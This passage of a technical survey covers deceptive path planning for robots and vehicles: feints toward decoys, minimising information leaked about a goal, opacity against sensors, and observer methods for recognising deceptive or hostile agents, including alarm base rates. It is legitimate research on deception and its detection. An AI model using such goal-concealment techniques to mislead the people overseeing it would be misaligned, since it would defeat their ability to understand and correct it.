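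At β = 0.25, the observer expects so little efficiency that a feint is no longer worthwhile, and the shortest route has the lowest penalty. As β approaches zero, every goal becomes equally probable wherever the agent goes. The exaggeration penalty is then 1 everywhere, so the total equals the number of steps, which the shortest path minimises. The ambiguity penalty is 0 everywhere, so the program that minimises steps also chooses the shortest path.

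Savas and colleagues found the same pattern on a grid with obstacles, where each step had a cost of 10. At α = 1 or below, the exaggerating agent only had to avoid the squares that a perfectly efficient agent might use. At α = 5 and 6, it had to go closer to the decoy to have any effect. With α = 6 and γₐ = 0.8, it went to the decoy and then to the real goal. At α = 20 and above, it took the shortest path.

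### Two tests with viewers

Savas and colleagues tested only exaggeration, because Dragan and colleagues had found it more deceptive than ambiguity. They showed each online viewer the first 25, 50, 75 or 90% of one path, then asked which goal the agent was heading for and how confident the viewer was.

Study 1 had 320 viewers and compared four methods on a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two goals. The methods were the linear programs, the gradient descent of Dragan and colleagues, the rule of going to the decoy first, and the shortest path. The linear programs misled viewers about ten times as often as the shortest path did. The simple rule of going to the decoy did about as well, and both methods kept viewers guessing wrong up to the halfway point. Gradient descent revealed the goal after the first quarter. (The printed statistics for this study fit a test on 240 viewers and three methods,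 so they may leave out one method or belong to study 2.)

The simple rule worked because there was only one decoy, far from the real goal. Study 2 had 240 viewers, four candidate goals and three methods, with no separate shortest-path condition. The rule sent the agent to the decoy nearest the real goal, but that decoy lay on the shortest path, so the agent made no detour. The linear programs misled significantly more viewers than the rule did.

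This is a hard test of the rule because choosing the decoy with Masters and Sardina's tipping-point formula might have produced a better path.

In study 2, gradient descent did about as well as the linear programs on viewers' first guesses and on their confidence. But when viewers also named the second most likely goal, the linear programs kept the real goal out of both guesses significantly more often. This would matter if, for example, a convoy's enemy had two assassins and could send one to each guessed destination.

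Both studies support the choice of path, but because the outcomes of the agent's moves were deterministic, they do not test how well people infer the goal of an agent whose detours could be accidents.

### Thirty minutes or forty

Savas and colleagues reintroduced chance in an example of driving through Manhattan. They used Uber's speed data to estimate a range of travel times for each road and the probability of each time. Each state in this MDP combines a place with the time elapsed, in half-minute steps, so a 40-minute limit makes the problem 80 times as large as the road map.

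The agent had to arrive within the time limit with a probability of at least 0.8. With a limit of 30 minutes, it took the shortest route, because any feint would have made it late too often. With 40 minutes, it drove towards the decoy before turning to the real goal. Such a policy depends on the time elapsed, so it can also cut a feint short when traffic is slow.

A fixed limit, like the maximum distance that Xu and colleagues set, is simpler but suits only predictable journeys. *Deceptive Path Planning via Count-Based Reinforcement Learning under Specific Time Constraint* (2024), from the same university, limits travel time. The agent's state includes the time already spent, so a detour can be worthwhile early on but not later. The planner learns by trial and error, with a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely met. Its paths were on average 12.53% more deceptive than those of older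 methods, which have no explicit time limit.

If any road may be blocked, no route can guarantee arrival within 40 minutes, so a planner with a fixed limit would find no solution. A constraint on the probability of arriving on time avoids this problem, but it does not limit how late the agent may be. With a required probability of 0.8, for example, one convoy in five could arrive an hour late.

Ornik and Topcu's method needs neither kind of limit, because the agent earns no reward during the time it spends on a feint. But the agent must know how much a successful deception is worth. When that value is unknown, a designer can choose a weight for deception instead.

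### Paying for deception by the metre

*Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, 2022) uses such a weight in Adversarial RRT*, a planner for vehicles that cannot turn on the spot. The observer is a neural network that predicts the goal from the vehicle's movements.

The underlying method, RRT*, picks random points on the map and connects each one to a growing tree of paths by the cheapest link. It then checks whether the new point offers any of its neighbours a cheaper route from the start, and reconnects them if so. Normally the cost of a path is its length. Adversarial RRT* changes this to

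∫ (1 − w · D) ds

where ds is a short stretch of the path, D is its deception score and w is a weight between 0 and 1. D is either the entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1, or the probability of the leading decoy minus that of the real goal. At w = 0.4, a metre with the highest possible score costs as much as 0.6 ordinary metres. At w = 1 it is free.

The planner calculates D using its own neural network as a stand-in for the observer's. Nichols trained each network on a separate set of 40,000 near-optimal paths, so the planner had no access to the observer's network. Neither network had learned to expect deception. Because the two networks had the same design and learned from the same kind of path, the test is easier than one against an unfamiliar observer.

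With five candidate goals and near-optimal routes, the observer's network identified the vehicle's goal 46% of the time, averaged over whole paths. Simulation cut this to 10%, with paths only 16% longer than optimal, and entropy cut it to about 17%. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so simulation misled the network rather than just hiding the goal. Purely random paths, from the simpler RRT method, also confused the network but were about 40% longer than optimal. Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, report the same main figures.

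Unlike the linear programs, Adversarial RRT* does not guarantee the best path. The network's score for a stretch depends on the whole route the vehicle took to reach it. A path that scores better up to one point may spoil the deception later, and the planner may already have discarded the worse-scoring path that would have been better overall. For the same reason, whenever the planner reconnects a point, it has to recalculate every path beyond it.

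Nichols also tested whether deception helped a vehicle deliver cargo to one of five goals before a pirate vehicle got there. The pirate was equally fast and started in the middle of the goals. Every second, it headed for the goal that the observer's network rated most likely. The cargo arrived first on 52.8% of near-optimal paths, 75.4% of simulation paths and 74% of entropy paths, with 500 paths of each kind. Both kinds of deception did much better than near-optimal paths, but the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. The planner did not take the pirate's position or movements into account, and Nichols suggests that doing so could raise the success rate. A belief-induced reward would be one way to include them.

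A weight also gives the designer no direct control over the length of the path. In a simulated delivery by a fixed-wing drone over a 10 km square, the simulation method with w = 0.4 reduced the network's accuracy from 47% to 19%, but the paths were 29% longer than optimal. The entropy method with w = 1 reduced accuracy to 27%, with paths 22% longer than optimal. The designer has to try several weights on each map to find out how much they lengthen the path. In some settings the designer can calculate a limit on the loss from deception, as in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), which concerns agents that conceal their reward function.

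### Replanning on the way, alone or as a team

If the goals, the map or the weight change, the planners above must replan. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a policy that works from the agent's immediate surroundings, so it can handle new maps and let the user adjust the level of deception without retraining. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and plans only a few steps ahead.

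At each round, the planner lists every possible sequence of, say, three moves and gives each one a cost C, a weighted sum of terms for progress towards the real goal, deception and, if required, time and smoothness. It picks a sequence with probability proportional to exp(−λC), carries out some or all of it, and starts again. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but here it describes the agent's own choices. With a high λ, the agent nearly always chooses the lowest-cost sequence, and lowering λ makes it less predictable.

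Since the weights can change at every round, the agent can feint strongly at first and less later, or switch abruptly from the decoy to the real goal. It can also follow a moving decoy. On the grid that Savas and colleagues had used, the agent's paths stayed close to their linear-programming solution at λ = 12 and spread out around it at λ = 4. This shows that short-range planning can reproduce the best path in a simple case with parameters tuned for it, but not that the planner would find the best path on an unfamiliar map.

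The planner's measures of deception are cruder than those of Savas and colleagues because they use distances and leave out the observer's probabilities. For ambiguity, the agent tries to stay equally far from the real goal and the decoy, which works if both are equally far from the start. In the grid example they are not. An agent two squares east and four north is at a distance of 4 from each goal, yet the cost formula gives B a probability of 0.98. The experiments also did not test the paths on viewers or a goal-recognition program. One experiment measured how far the agent's direction of travel leaned towards the decoy, and all 500 exaggerated paths leaned that way.

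For a team, the planner chooses one sequence of moves for each agent. If the agents' costs are independent, the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. If the costs are linked, the planner has to consider every combination of sequences. With four possible moves and three steps, one agent has 64 sequences, two have 4,096 combinations and four have nearly 17 million. The paper suggests examining only the most promising combinations.

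In one experiment, two agents shared a budget of 1,500 steps and could use up to 450 of them for deception. The planner ruled out any joint move that would exceed this allowance or leave too little of the budget for the agents to reach their goals. The weight it gave to deception rose from 0.5 to 15 as the agents used the first half of the allowance, then fell over the second half. When detours were penalized four times as heavily for one agent as for the other, the other agent did more of the feinting.

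In other examples, two pairs of robots carry bars towards the same door before one pair turns to a different door, and three volleyball players run to one side of the net while a fourth keeps the real line of attack open. The players swap roles freely, so the blockers cannot identify the real attacker by watching one player. But the simulation has no moving blockers, because the planner, like those of Nichols and of Savas and colleagues, assumes an observer who only watches.

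## Limiting the information a trajectory gives away

To mislead an observer with a decoy, an agent has to predict how the observer will interpret its movements. An agent that cannot predict this can instead make its behaviour depend as little as possible on its goal. If it acts the same way whatever its goal, no method of inference can recover the goal from its actions. The mutual information between its goal and its actions measures how much the actions reveal about the goal.

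### Two goals at a fork

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an agent in state s, the mutual information between its goal and its action is

I(goal; action | s) = Σ P(g) Σ P(a | s, g) · log₂ [P(a | s, g) / P(a | s)]

The outer sum runs over the goals g and the inner sum over the actions a. P(a | s, g) is the agent's policy when its goal is g. P(a | s) is the average of these policies over all the goals, which is what someone who does not know the goal should expect. The inner sum is the relative entropy between the two, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. (Related work in control theory uses relative entropy to measure how far an agent departs from a policy that a supervisor has prescribed.)

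Suppose an agent with two equally probable goals, A and B, reaches a fork and can turn left or right.

| P(left), goal A | P(left), goal B | Entropy of the turn for a given goal | Mutual information | Best guesser is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |

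In the first two rows the agent acts the same way for both goals, so its policy for each goal equals the average policy and every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0. In the last row the average policy turns left half the time, and each goal contributes log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1, so the turn reveals the goal completely. In the third row the sum is 0.75 · log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.5 = 0.19. Even at this low value, an observer who guesses A after a left turn and B after a right turn will be right three times out of four.

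### Training an agent to hide or share its goal

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) built this quantity into reinforcement learning. The agent, Alice, learns to maximise her reward plus β times the mutual information. A positive β encourages her to reveal her goal, and a negative β to hide it. She trains alone, with no model of the observer.

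Strouse and colleagues tried two versions. Action information is the quantity defined above, averaged over the states Alice visits. State information is the mutual information between her goal and her location, for observers who cannot see her actions. They point out that if either is zero, nobody can guess the goal better than chance from the actions or the states alone. For state information, this holds only for guesses based on a single location. If Alice walked clockwise round a block for one goal and anticlockwise for the other, she would visit every square equally often and the state information would be zero, but two consecutive squares would reveal the goal.

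The first experiment used a 5-by-5 grid with a possible goal in each top corner. After training Alice, the researchers froze her policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who had to reach the same goal but could learn which corner it was in only by watching her. When Alice had learned to share, her first step was towards the correct side. When she had learned to hide, she went straight up and turned only when she had to, which added no steps to her journey. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal with the hiding Alice than with the sharing one. This was a harder test than one against a naive observer, because Bob had trained with that particular Alice and the researchers kept the best of ten Bobs for each.

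In the second experiment, each agent needed a key to open the correct one of two doors, and Bob had the shorter route. Alice could take the key for her door, which revealed her goal, or hide her goal by fetching a master key that opened both doors but was farther away. Without the extra term, or with a positive β, she took the shortest route and Bob beat or tied her nearly every time. With a negative β, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob beat or tied her much less than half the time.

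### Arriving reveals the goal

Like the convoy, the hiding Alice still reveals her goal when she arrives. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this while studying how to measure the power people have to reach their goals. Their observer sees the whole trajectory and guesses that the goal was whatever the agent achieved. If the agent fails with probability e, this guess is wrong with at most that probability. With N equally probable goals, of which a trajectory can achieve only one, Fano's inequality then gives

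I(goal; trajectory) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂ (N − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e), and e is no higher than the error rate of random guessing. A convoy that always reaches the right one of five destinations reveals all 2.32 bits. If it goes astray one time in ten, it still reveals at least 1.65 bits.

Alice's whole path therefore contains 1 bit of information whether she turns early or late. Her training favours turning late because it penalises every step at which she would have acted differently for the other goal, and an early turn usually means more such steps. Strouse and colleagues also cite Tsitsiklis and Xu, who derived an inverse relation between an agent's delay in reaching a secret goal and an adversary's ability to predict the goal.

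### Unpredictable paths

An agent might also try to hide by moving at random. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, maximise the entropy of the path,

H(path) = −Σ P(path) · log₂ P(path)

while requiring the agent to complete its task with a given probability. This entropy equals the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the entropy of the next move. The problem is convex in the expected visits, so a standard solver can find the best policy.

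Choosing between the available actions with equal probability does not always maximize the entropy of the path. In one of their examples, the first choice leads either to a second fork or to a single path, giving three paths in all. Equal probabilities at each fork give the paths probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The best policy chooses the branch with the second fork two thirds of the time, which makes the three paths equally probable and raises the entropy to 1.58 bits.

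Savas and colleagues tested such policies against an observer who identifies each move by asking yes-or-no questions. In a randomly generated MDP with 200 states, where the agent had to complete its task at least half the time, the observer needed about twice as many questions as with an older method of randomising. Stricter tasks made the paths easier to predict. If the agent is free to wander, its path entropy can grow without limit, so the planner also needs a cap on expected time. For tasks that never end, *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) uses entropy per step instead.

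The observer in these tests already knows the task, so the randomness hides only the route and may do nothing to hide a goal. On the grid from the first section, goal A is two squares west and four north of the start, and B is four east and six north. There are 15 shortest routes to A and 210 to B. An agent that picks one of them at random has a path entropy of 3.9 bits for A and 7.7 bits for B. But no shortest route to A goes east and none to B goes west, so the agent's first sideways step reveals its goal, after an average of 1.3 steps north. An agent that takes a fixed shortest route to each goal, going four squares north before turning, has a path entropy of zero for each, yet it hides its goal for four steps without lengthening its path. The mutual information between goal and path is the path entropy for someone who does not know the goal, minus the average path entropy for someone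 who does. Randomising can raise both entropies without reducing the difference.

### Habits that are hard to learn

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an observer who records an agent's moves and tries to estimate how probable each one is. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. For a state s, their measure of the information in one observed move is

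ι(s) = 1 / Σ p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and p is the probability of each. The reciprocal of ι(s) is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate from one move. With two equally probable next states, ι is 2. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 5.6, and if the agent always makes the same move it is infinite, because they treat one observation as enough to learn the habit.

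The planner minimises the expected total of ι over all the moves the observer sees, so the agent benefits from varying its moves and from making few of them in view. On an 11-by-11 grid, Karabag and colleagues compared the resulting policy with policies that maximised path entropy. When the time limit was long, the high-entropy agents wandered so much that the observer collected enough samples to estimate their behaviour well, even though each sample was less informative.

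This method protects an agent's habits rather than its goal. By this measure, the agent that always turns left at the fork leaks an infinite amount of information, though it reveals nothing about its goal. Hiding local habits also doesn't necessarily hide the overall route. In an example with four regions joined by bridges, the agent varied its steps within each region but left by the same bridge every time. Varying the bridges required a separate penalty, which increased the expected number of observed moves from 82 to 98.

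### Opacity

Some agents move through places that the observer can see only partly or not at all. A system is opaque if the observer cannot tell from the available signals whether a secret is true. In the older, yes-or-no form of opacity, every behaviour that involves the secret must produce the same signals as some behaviour that does not. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) show in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* that a system can meet this condition even when the observer is almost sure of the secret, for example if two paths produce the same signals but the one involving the secret has a probability of 0.99. A k-ambiguous plan has the same weakness.

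Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, had replaced the yes-or-no test with conditional entropy. For a secret Z and observations Y,

H(Z | Y) = −Σ P(z, y) · log₂ P(z | y)

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the observer has seen the signals. The agent maximises it while earning at least a set reward. The observer knows the map, the sensors and the agent's policy, but not which actions the agent takes.

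In their test, a robot moved for ten steps on a grid with four sensors, each of which detected it 90% of the time when it was in range. The secret was whether it finished on one of certain squares. The trained policy reached 0.930 bits out of a possible 1. By Fano's inequality, even the best guesser would be right at most about 65% of the time. (The simplified form of the inequality in the 2025 paper divides by zero when a secret has only two values, but the full form works.)

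Shi and colleagues compared this with policies that earned a bonus for random actions. The entropy of the secret stayed below 0.4 bits however large the bonus was, so a good guesser would be right at least 80% of the time. The more random policies also failed to earn the required reward. The trained robot did better because it moved between the sensors' ranges in a way that confused the observer, while the random policies took no account of the sensors. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage, though, because a robot that wanders at random may rarely finish on a secret square, and the observer could then guess "no" without looking at the signals.

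The agent has an unusual advantage in this test because it controls how often the secret is true. A robot that always had to finish on a secret square would score zero, since an observer who knew its policy would know this in advance. A second test removed the advantage by using the robot's starting corner, one of four, as the secret. The best policy in that test left the observer with only 0.329 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty.

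The 2025 paper reports 0.888 bits for the final square on a new grid with less reliable sensors, and 1.01 out of 1.58 bits for three possible starting points. Shi and colleagues also show that memory can help. In their example, an agent has two steps to leave its starting point. It moves at random to one of two places, one of which is secret, and a sensor there detects it half the time at each step. An agent that remembers how long it has waited can leave at the second step, so the sensor has only one chance to detect it, and 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain. An agent without memory must leave with the same probability at each step, and their formula gives at most about 0.41 bits.

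These observers know the whole policy. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) returns to yes-or-no opacity for an intermediate case where the intruder does not know the controller's policy but can overhear its decisions as it makes them.

### What a limit guarantees

A limit on mutual information or a minimum conditional entropy applies to every method of inference, a guarantee that a deceptive path lacks. With two goals, an agent that always feints towards the decoy reveals a full bit with its first move to anyone who knows the habit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that swapping which behaviour goes with which goal leaves the mutual information unchanged, so an agent that always misleads scores the same as one that always signals its real goal. The robot in Dragan and colleagues' last study avoided this problem by lying at random half the time,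 so the goal it suggested gave no information about the real one.

The disadvantage of limiting information is that the agent gives up the chance to mislead the observer. If the trajectory gives away no information, the observer keeps their initial beliefs. Nichols's simulated vehicles did better than this, since the neural network used to observe them performed worse than random guessing. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* makes the same distinction between privacy methods, which create uncertainty, and deception, which creates false beliefs.

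*Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) starts from the observation that a controller that steers efficiently towards a goal makes that goal easy to infer. The paper's controller keeps the relative entropy between the true goal and the observer's estimate above a threshold with high probability, provided that the vehicle has enough room to stray from its planned path. The estimate comes from one particular particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses about the destination and arrival time. Although the guarantee uses information theory, it does not cover an observer with a better method of estimation.

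The general limits also require the designer to know everything the observer can see. A limit of zero protects the goal whatever the observer believed beforehand, but the protection from a higher limit depends on the prior probability of each goal. Because mutual information is an average, a low limit can still allow the agent to reveal its goal completely on some journeys. With two equally probable goals, an agent that does this on one journey in twenty and reveals nothing on the others leaks an average of only 0.05 bits per journey. Mutual information also does not measure how useful a disclosure is to an observer who can intervene, so some later work uses the value of information instead.

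Researchers have begun to apply these limits to language models. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) describes training agents so that a private fact has little effect on what an unauthorised observer sees. It measures this effect by total variation, the most that the fact can change the probability of any event the observer could see. If the total variation is at most 0.1 and the fact has two equally likely values, the observer can guess the right one at most 55% of the time.

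A program can calculate such quantities exactly for a small grid, but has to estimate them for text. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) penalises the mutual information between each agent's output and the data it should protect, using a neural network to estimate it. Such estimates approach the true value from below, so an estimate may be low even when the output leaks protected data.

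## Recognising the goal of an agent that may be deceiving

Most of the planners described so far aim to fool a naive observer, who expects every agent to be efficient. Other researchers have studied what an observer can do about an agent that may be deceiving. A path on the grid from the first section illustrates the problem. The real goal, A, is two squares west and four north of the start, and the decoy, B, is four east and six north. The agent walks four squares east and four north, as if it were going to B, then turns west and walks to A.

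The table gives the probability of A, starting where the agent turns, calculated with the cost formula at β = 1 and with a more cautious formula from 2019.

| Steps taken | Distance to A | Distance to B | P(A), cost formula | Rationality measure | P(A), cautious formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
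| 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

After 11 steps, the agent has taken three steps away from B and is closer to A, but the cost formula still gives B a probability of 0.88. Two steps later, it gives A a probability of 0.88. By step 11 the agent has wasted at least six steps whichever goal it has, so no efficient agent would have taken this route. The formula does not account for this because it only compares the goals with each other.

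### Losing confidence when effort is wasted

The cautious formula comes from Masters and Sardina's paper on rational and irrational agents. They start from the problem that an observer who doesn't know the goal cannot tell whether an action is wasteful. In their example, a cook may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted work if the cook is making fried eggs, but not if the dish is boiled potatoes. Heating the oven doesn't help with any of the three, so the observer can call it irrational without knowing which dish the cook is making.

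Their rationality measure applies this idea to everything the agent has done so far:

RM = max over g of optc(s, g) / optc(s, o, g)

Here optc(s, o, g) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for goal g that includes the observed actions o. The measure is 1 if the agent has acted efficiently for at least one goal, and falls as the agent wastes effort for all of them. The recogniser then uses the Boltzmann formula with β = RM^γ, where the constant γ controls how fast its confidence falls as RM falls. After 11 steps in the example, the lowest-cost journeys that include the observed moves cost 14 for A and 16 for B, so RM is the larger of 6/14 and 10/16, or 0.625. With γ = 2, β is 0.39 and the probability of B drops from 0.88 to 0.69.

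Older formulas can give the leading goal a higher probability as the agent's behaviour gets more erratic. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, an agent walks efficiently towards one of three goals and then keeps looping back to the same square. With β = 0.1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives the goal it first walked towards a probability of 0.42 on the first visit to the square and 0.48 on the tenth. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal's probability always rises in this way when the agent wastes the same effort for every goal. Vered and colleagues' formula uses the ratio of costs instead of the difference, and ends up giving the most distant goal the highest probability.

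The cautious formula lowers the goal's probability from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.34 on the tenth, close to an even split. On a zigzag path, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a few steps later, gives another more than 0.99. The cautious formula gives the same two goals 0.63 and 0.60. These are calculations for hand-drawn paths, and Masters and Sardina did not test the formula on a set of real or simulated deceivers.

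Masters and Sardina prove that the cautious formula always ranks the goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's, so the last deceptive point is unchanged and the observer identifies the real goal no sooner. The formula also doesn't protect the observer before the turn. The first eight steps are an efficient start to a journey to B, so RM is 1 and the cautious observer is as sure of the decoy as the naive one. After the turn, the cautious observer stays doubtful even when the agent reaches A. Masters and Sardina leave open how to restore confidence in an agent that seems to be moving efficiently again.

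RM cannot detect deception that does not lengthen the path. For example, it never drops below 1 on the shortest path that goes four squares north before turning west to A.

The longer journal version, *Expecting the unexpected* (2021), strengthens the earlier result by showing that observers who use only the agent's current location get the same probabilities as observers who use the whole route, not just the same ranking of goals. But the rationality measure depends on how far the agent has travelled, so an observer can no longer work out in advance how confident to be at each location on the map.

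### Hostile agents and suspicious behaviour

Earlier work on hostile agents focused more on hidden actions and dangerous goals than on misleading routes. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) extended a theory of plan recognition to agents that actively resist having their plans inferred. It dropped the usual assumption that the observer sees every action, so the recogniser has to allow for concealed steps. In the grid example, the agent conceals no steps, but the observer still gets its goal wrong.

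*Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) lets the observer choose between explanations by their expected utility as well as their probability. Suppose a passenger's behaviour has a 2% probability of being part of an attack, and that ignoring an attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless check. The expected harm of ignoring the passenger is then about 20 times that of checking, although the innocent explanation is far more probable.

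Their later chapter, *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, describes two ways to find a hostile agent. The observer can look for behaviour known to be suspicious, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowded place, or for departures from normal behaviour. In keyhole recognition, the agent acts as if nobody were watching, so these methods address harmful goals but not attempts to disguise them.

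Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, argue that suspicion is a property of the observer rather than of the behaviour alone. The same actions may worry one guard and not another, depending on what each expects and fears. Their model therefore includes a set of "risky" goals, meaning those the observer believes would do harm. They wanted to generate examples for training guards and detection programs, and they defined three kinds of behaviour:

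- Obfuscation keeps a risky goal about as probable as some other goal.
- Loitering is aimless movement near a risky goal, at about the radius within which that goal is always the most probable.
- Deception follows a "shoe-tying" algorithm, after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace. The agent covers half the remaining distance to the risky goal, makes a detour to a random place, and repeats this until it reaches the same radius.

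Thirty people watched videos of warehouse robots that might steal boxes, hospital robots that might damage a scanner, and deliveries of chemicals that might be combined to make a bomb. They knew that some agents might be malicious. They could press a button marked "Suspicious" and then another marked "Stop".

| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Stopped | Steps from a risky goal when marked | Actions between "Suspicious" and "Stop" |
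| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct to a risky goal | 92% | 81% | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 74% | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88% | 79% | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 14.6 | 8.2 |

Obfuscating and deceptive agents got significantly closer to the risky goal before viewers marked them. Viewers marked agents that went straight to a risky goal slightly more often than any others, so by this measure the abstract's claim that the three behaviours were more suspicious than the baselines holds only for the safe baseline. Viewers watched loitering agents longest before stopping them.

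All the evasive agents were heading for risky goals. Because no videos showed agents moving evasively and then doing something harmless, the study cannot separate suspicion of evasive movement from fear of the destination. It does support the claim that suspicion depends on the observer. Participants had trouble following the chemical deliveries in early trials, and in the final study their odds of marking a safe chemical delivery as suspicious were 46 times those for a safe hospital robot.

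### Lessons from stage magic

In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) propose a recogniser that predicts which goal a fallible human will believe an agent has, even if that belief is wrong. In a second 2021 article, *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic*, they derive its parts from conjuring tricks, which fool even audiences who expect deception. Such a recogniser has to represent what people notice, what they remember and how strongly they hold on to a belief.

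To represent attention, the model replaces the single observation at each step with a set of simultaneous events. The observer records only the event with the highest product of magnitude (how much it attracts attention) and relevance (how well it fits an efficient plan for some known goal). In a version of the cups and balls trick by the magicians Penn and Teller, Penn juggles three small balls and announces that this is misdirection, just before a lifted cup reveals a baseball.

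The memory model shrinks the magnitude of each stored observation at every step until the observer forgets it. The earliest place the observer still remembers then becomes the start of the path, which changes every cost difference. This can work against a deceiver. In the grid example, suppose the observer has forgotten everything before the turn and considers both goals equally likely. One step west then moves towards A and away from B, so the observer gives A a probability of 0.88. An observer who remembers the whole path gives A only 0.002 at that point.

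Belief is the most important part for an agent that feints. In the vanishing ball trick, a magician throws a ball up and catches it twice, then only pretends to throw it, and most people report seeing it leave the hand. The model represents this sort of expectation by using the probabilities from each step as the prior probabilities for the next:

P(g at step t) ∝ exp(−β · costdif) · P(g at step t − 1)

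Here β measures how strongly the last move supported the leading goal. It is 1 if the move was on a shortest path to that goal, and exp(−2), or about 0.14, if the move was a step directly away from it on a grid. In one of Masters and colleagues' examples, an agent zigzags between two decoys before going to its real goal. When the agent arrives, the ordinary formula gives the real goal the highest probability, 0.49, while the extended model gives it 0.04 and the first decoy 0.96.

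Updating the priors at every step counts the early moves again each time, because the cost difference already covers the whole remembered route. Masters and colleagues present this updating as a more careful use of Bayes' rule, but correct Bayesian updating would count each move once. On the 14-step path to A, with β fixed at 1 and nothing forgotten, the odds in favour of B would be about 10²⁵ to 1 when the agent reached A. The formula is better understood as a model of stubbornness, for which an experiment by Vered and colleagues provides some evidence. People in the experiment committed to a goal too early and stuck with it when the probabilities should have changed.

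The second article applies the model to MindTrails, a game in which one player secretly links two points on a board with red tokens and the other tries to work out which two. In a worked example, the ordinary recogniser ranks the true pair first after two turns, with a probability of 0.21, while the extended one assigns a probability of 0.30 to a false pair. Masters and colleagues had not yet tested, in this game or any other, whether people make the errors the model predicts.

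### What an alarm is worth

Detecting a feint reveals the real goal only if there are two candidates, and an apparent feint may be an innocent detour. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a recogniser for people who confuse one goal with another, plan badly or make mistakes in carrying out a plan, such as locking themselves out of the house. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that people compare how efficiently someone moves with how efficiently that person usually moves, which a guard cannot do with a passenger they have never seen before.

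Innocent agents also usually far outnumber hostile ones. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* sets its recognition problem in a large, mostly harmless population for this reason. If p is the share of agents that are hostile, h the share of hostile agents that raise an alarm, and f the share of innocent agents that do, then

P(hostile | alarm) = h · p / (h · p + f · (1 − p))

The video study gives h = 0.884 for deceptive agents and f = 0.23 for agents that went straight to a safe goal. The table applies these rates to 10,000 agents.

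| Share of agents that are hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 in 5, as in the study | 7,072 | 460 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 884 | 2,070 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 88 | 2,277 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 2,298 | 0.4% |

At an airport where one passenger in 1,000 is hostile, only about one alarm in 260 would be for a hostile passenger. For at least half of the alarms to be correct, no more than about one innocent passenger in 1,100 could trigger one. A real airport might have more false alarms, because passengers who get lost or wait for friends probably look more suspicious than robots that go straight to a safe goal. But participants may have become quicker to press the button than a guard would be, because they saw so many dangerous agents.

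Repeating the check helps only if the errors are independent. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds that a passenger is hostile by 0.884 / 0.23, or about 3.8. It would take six alarms in a row to make hostility more likely than not, and fewer than half of hostile passengers would set off all six. In practice the errors would not be independent, since a lost passenger looks lost to every guard.

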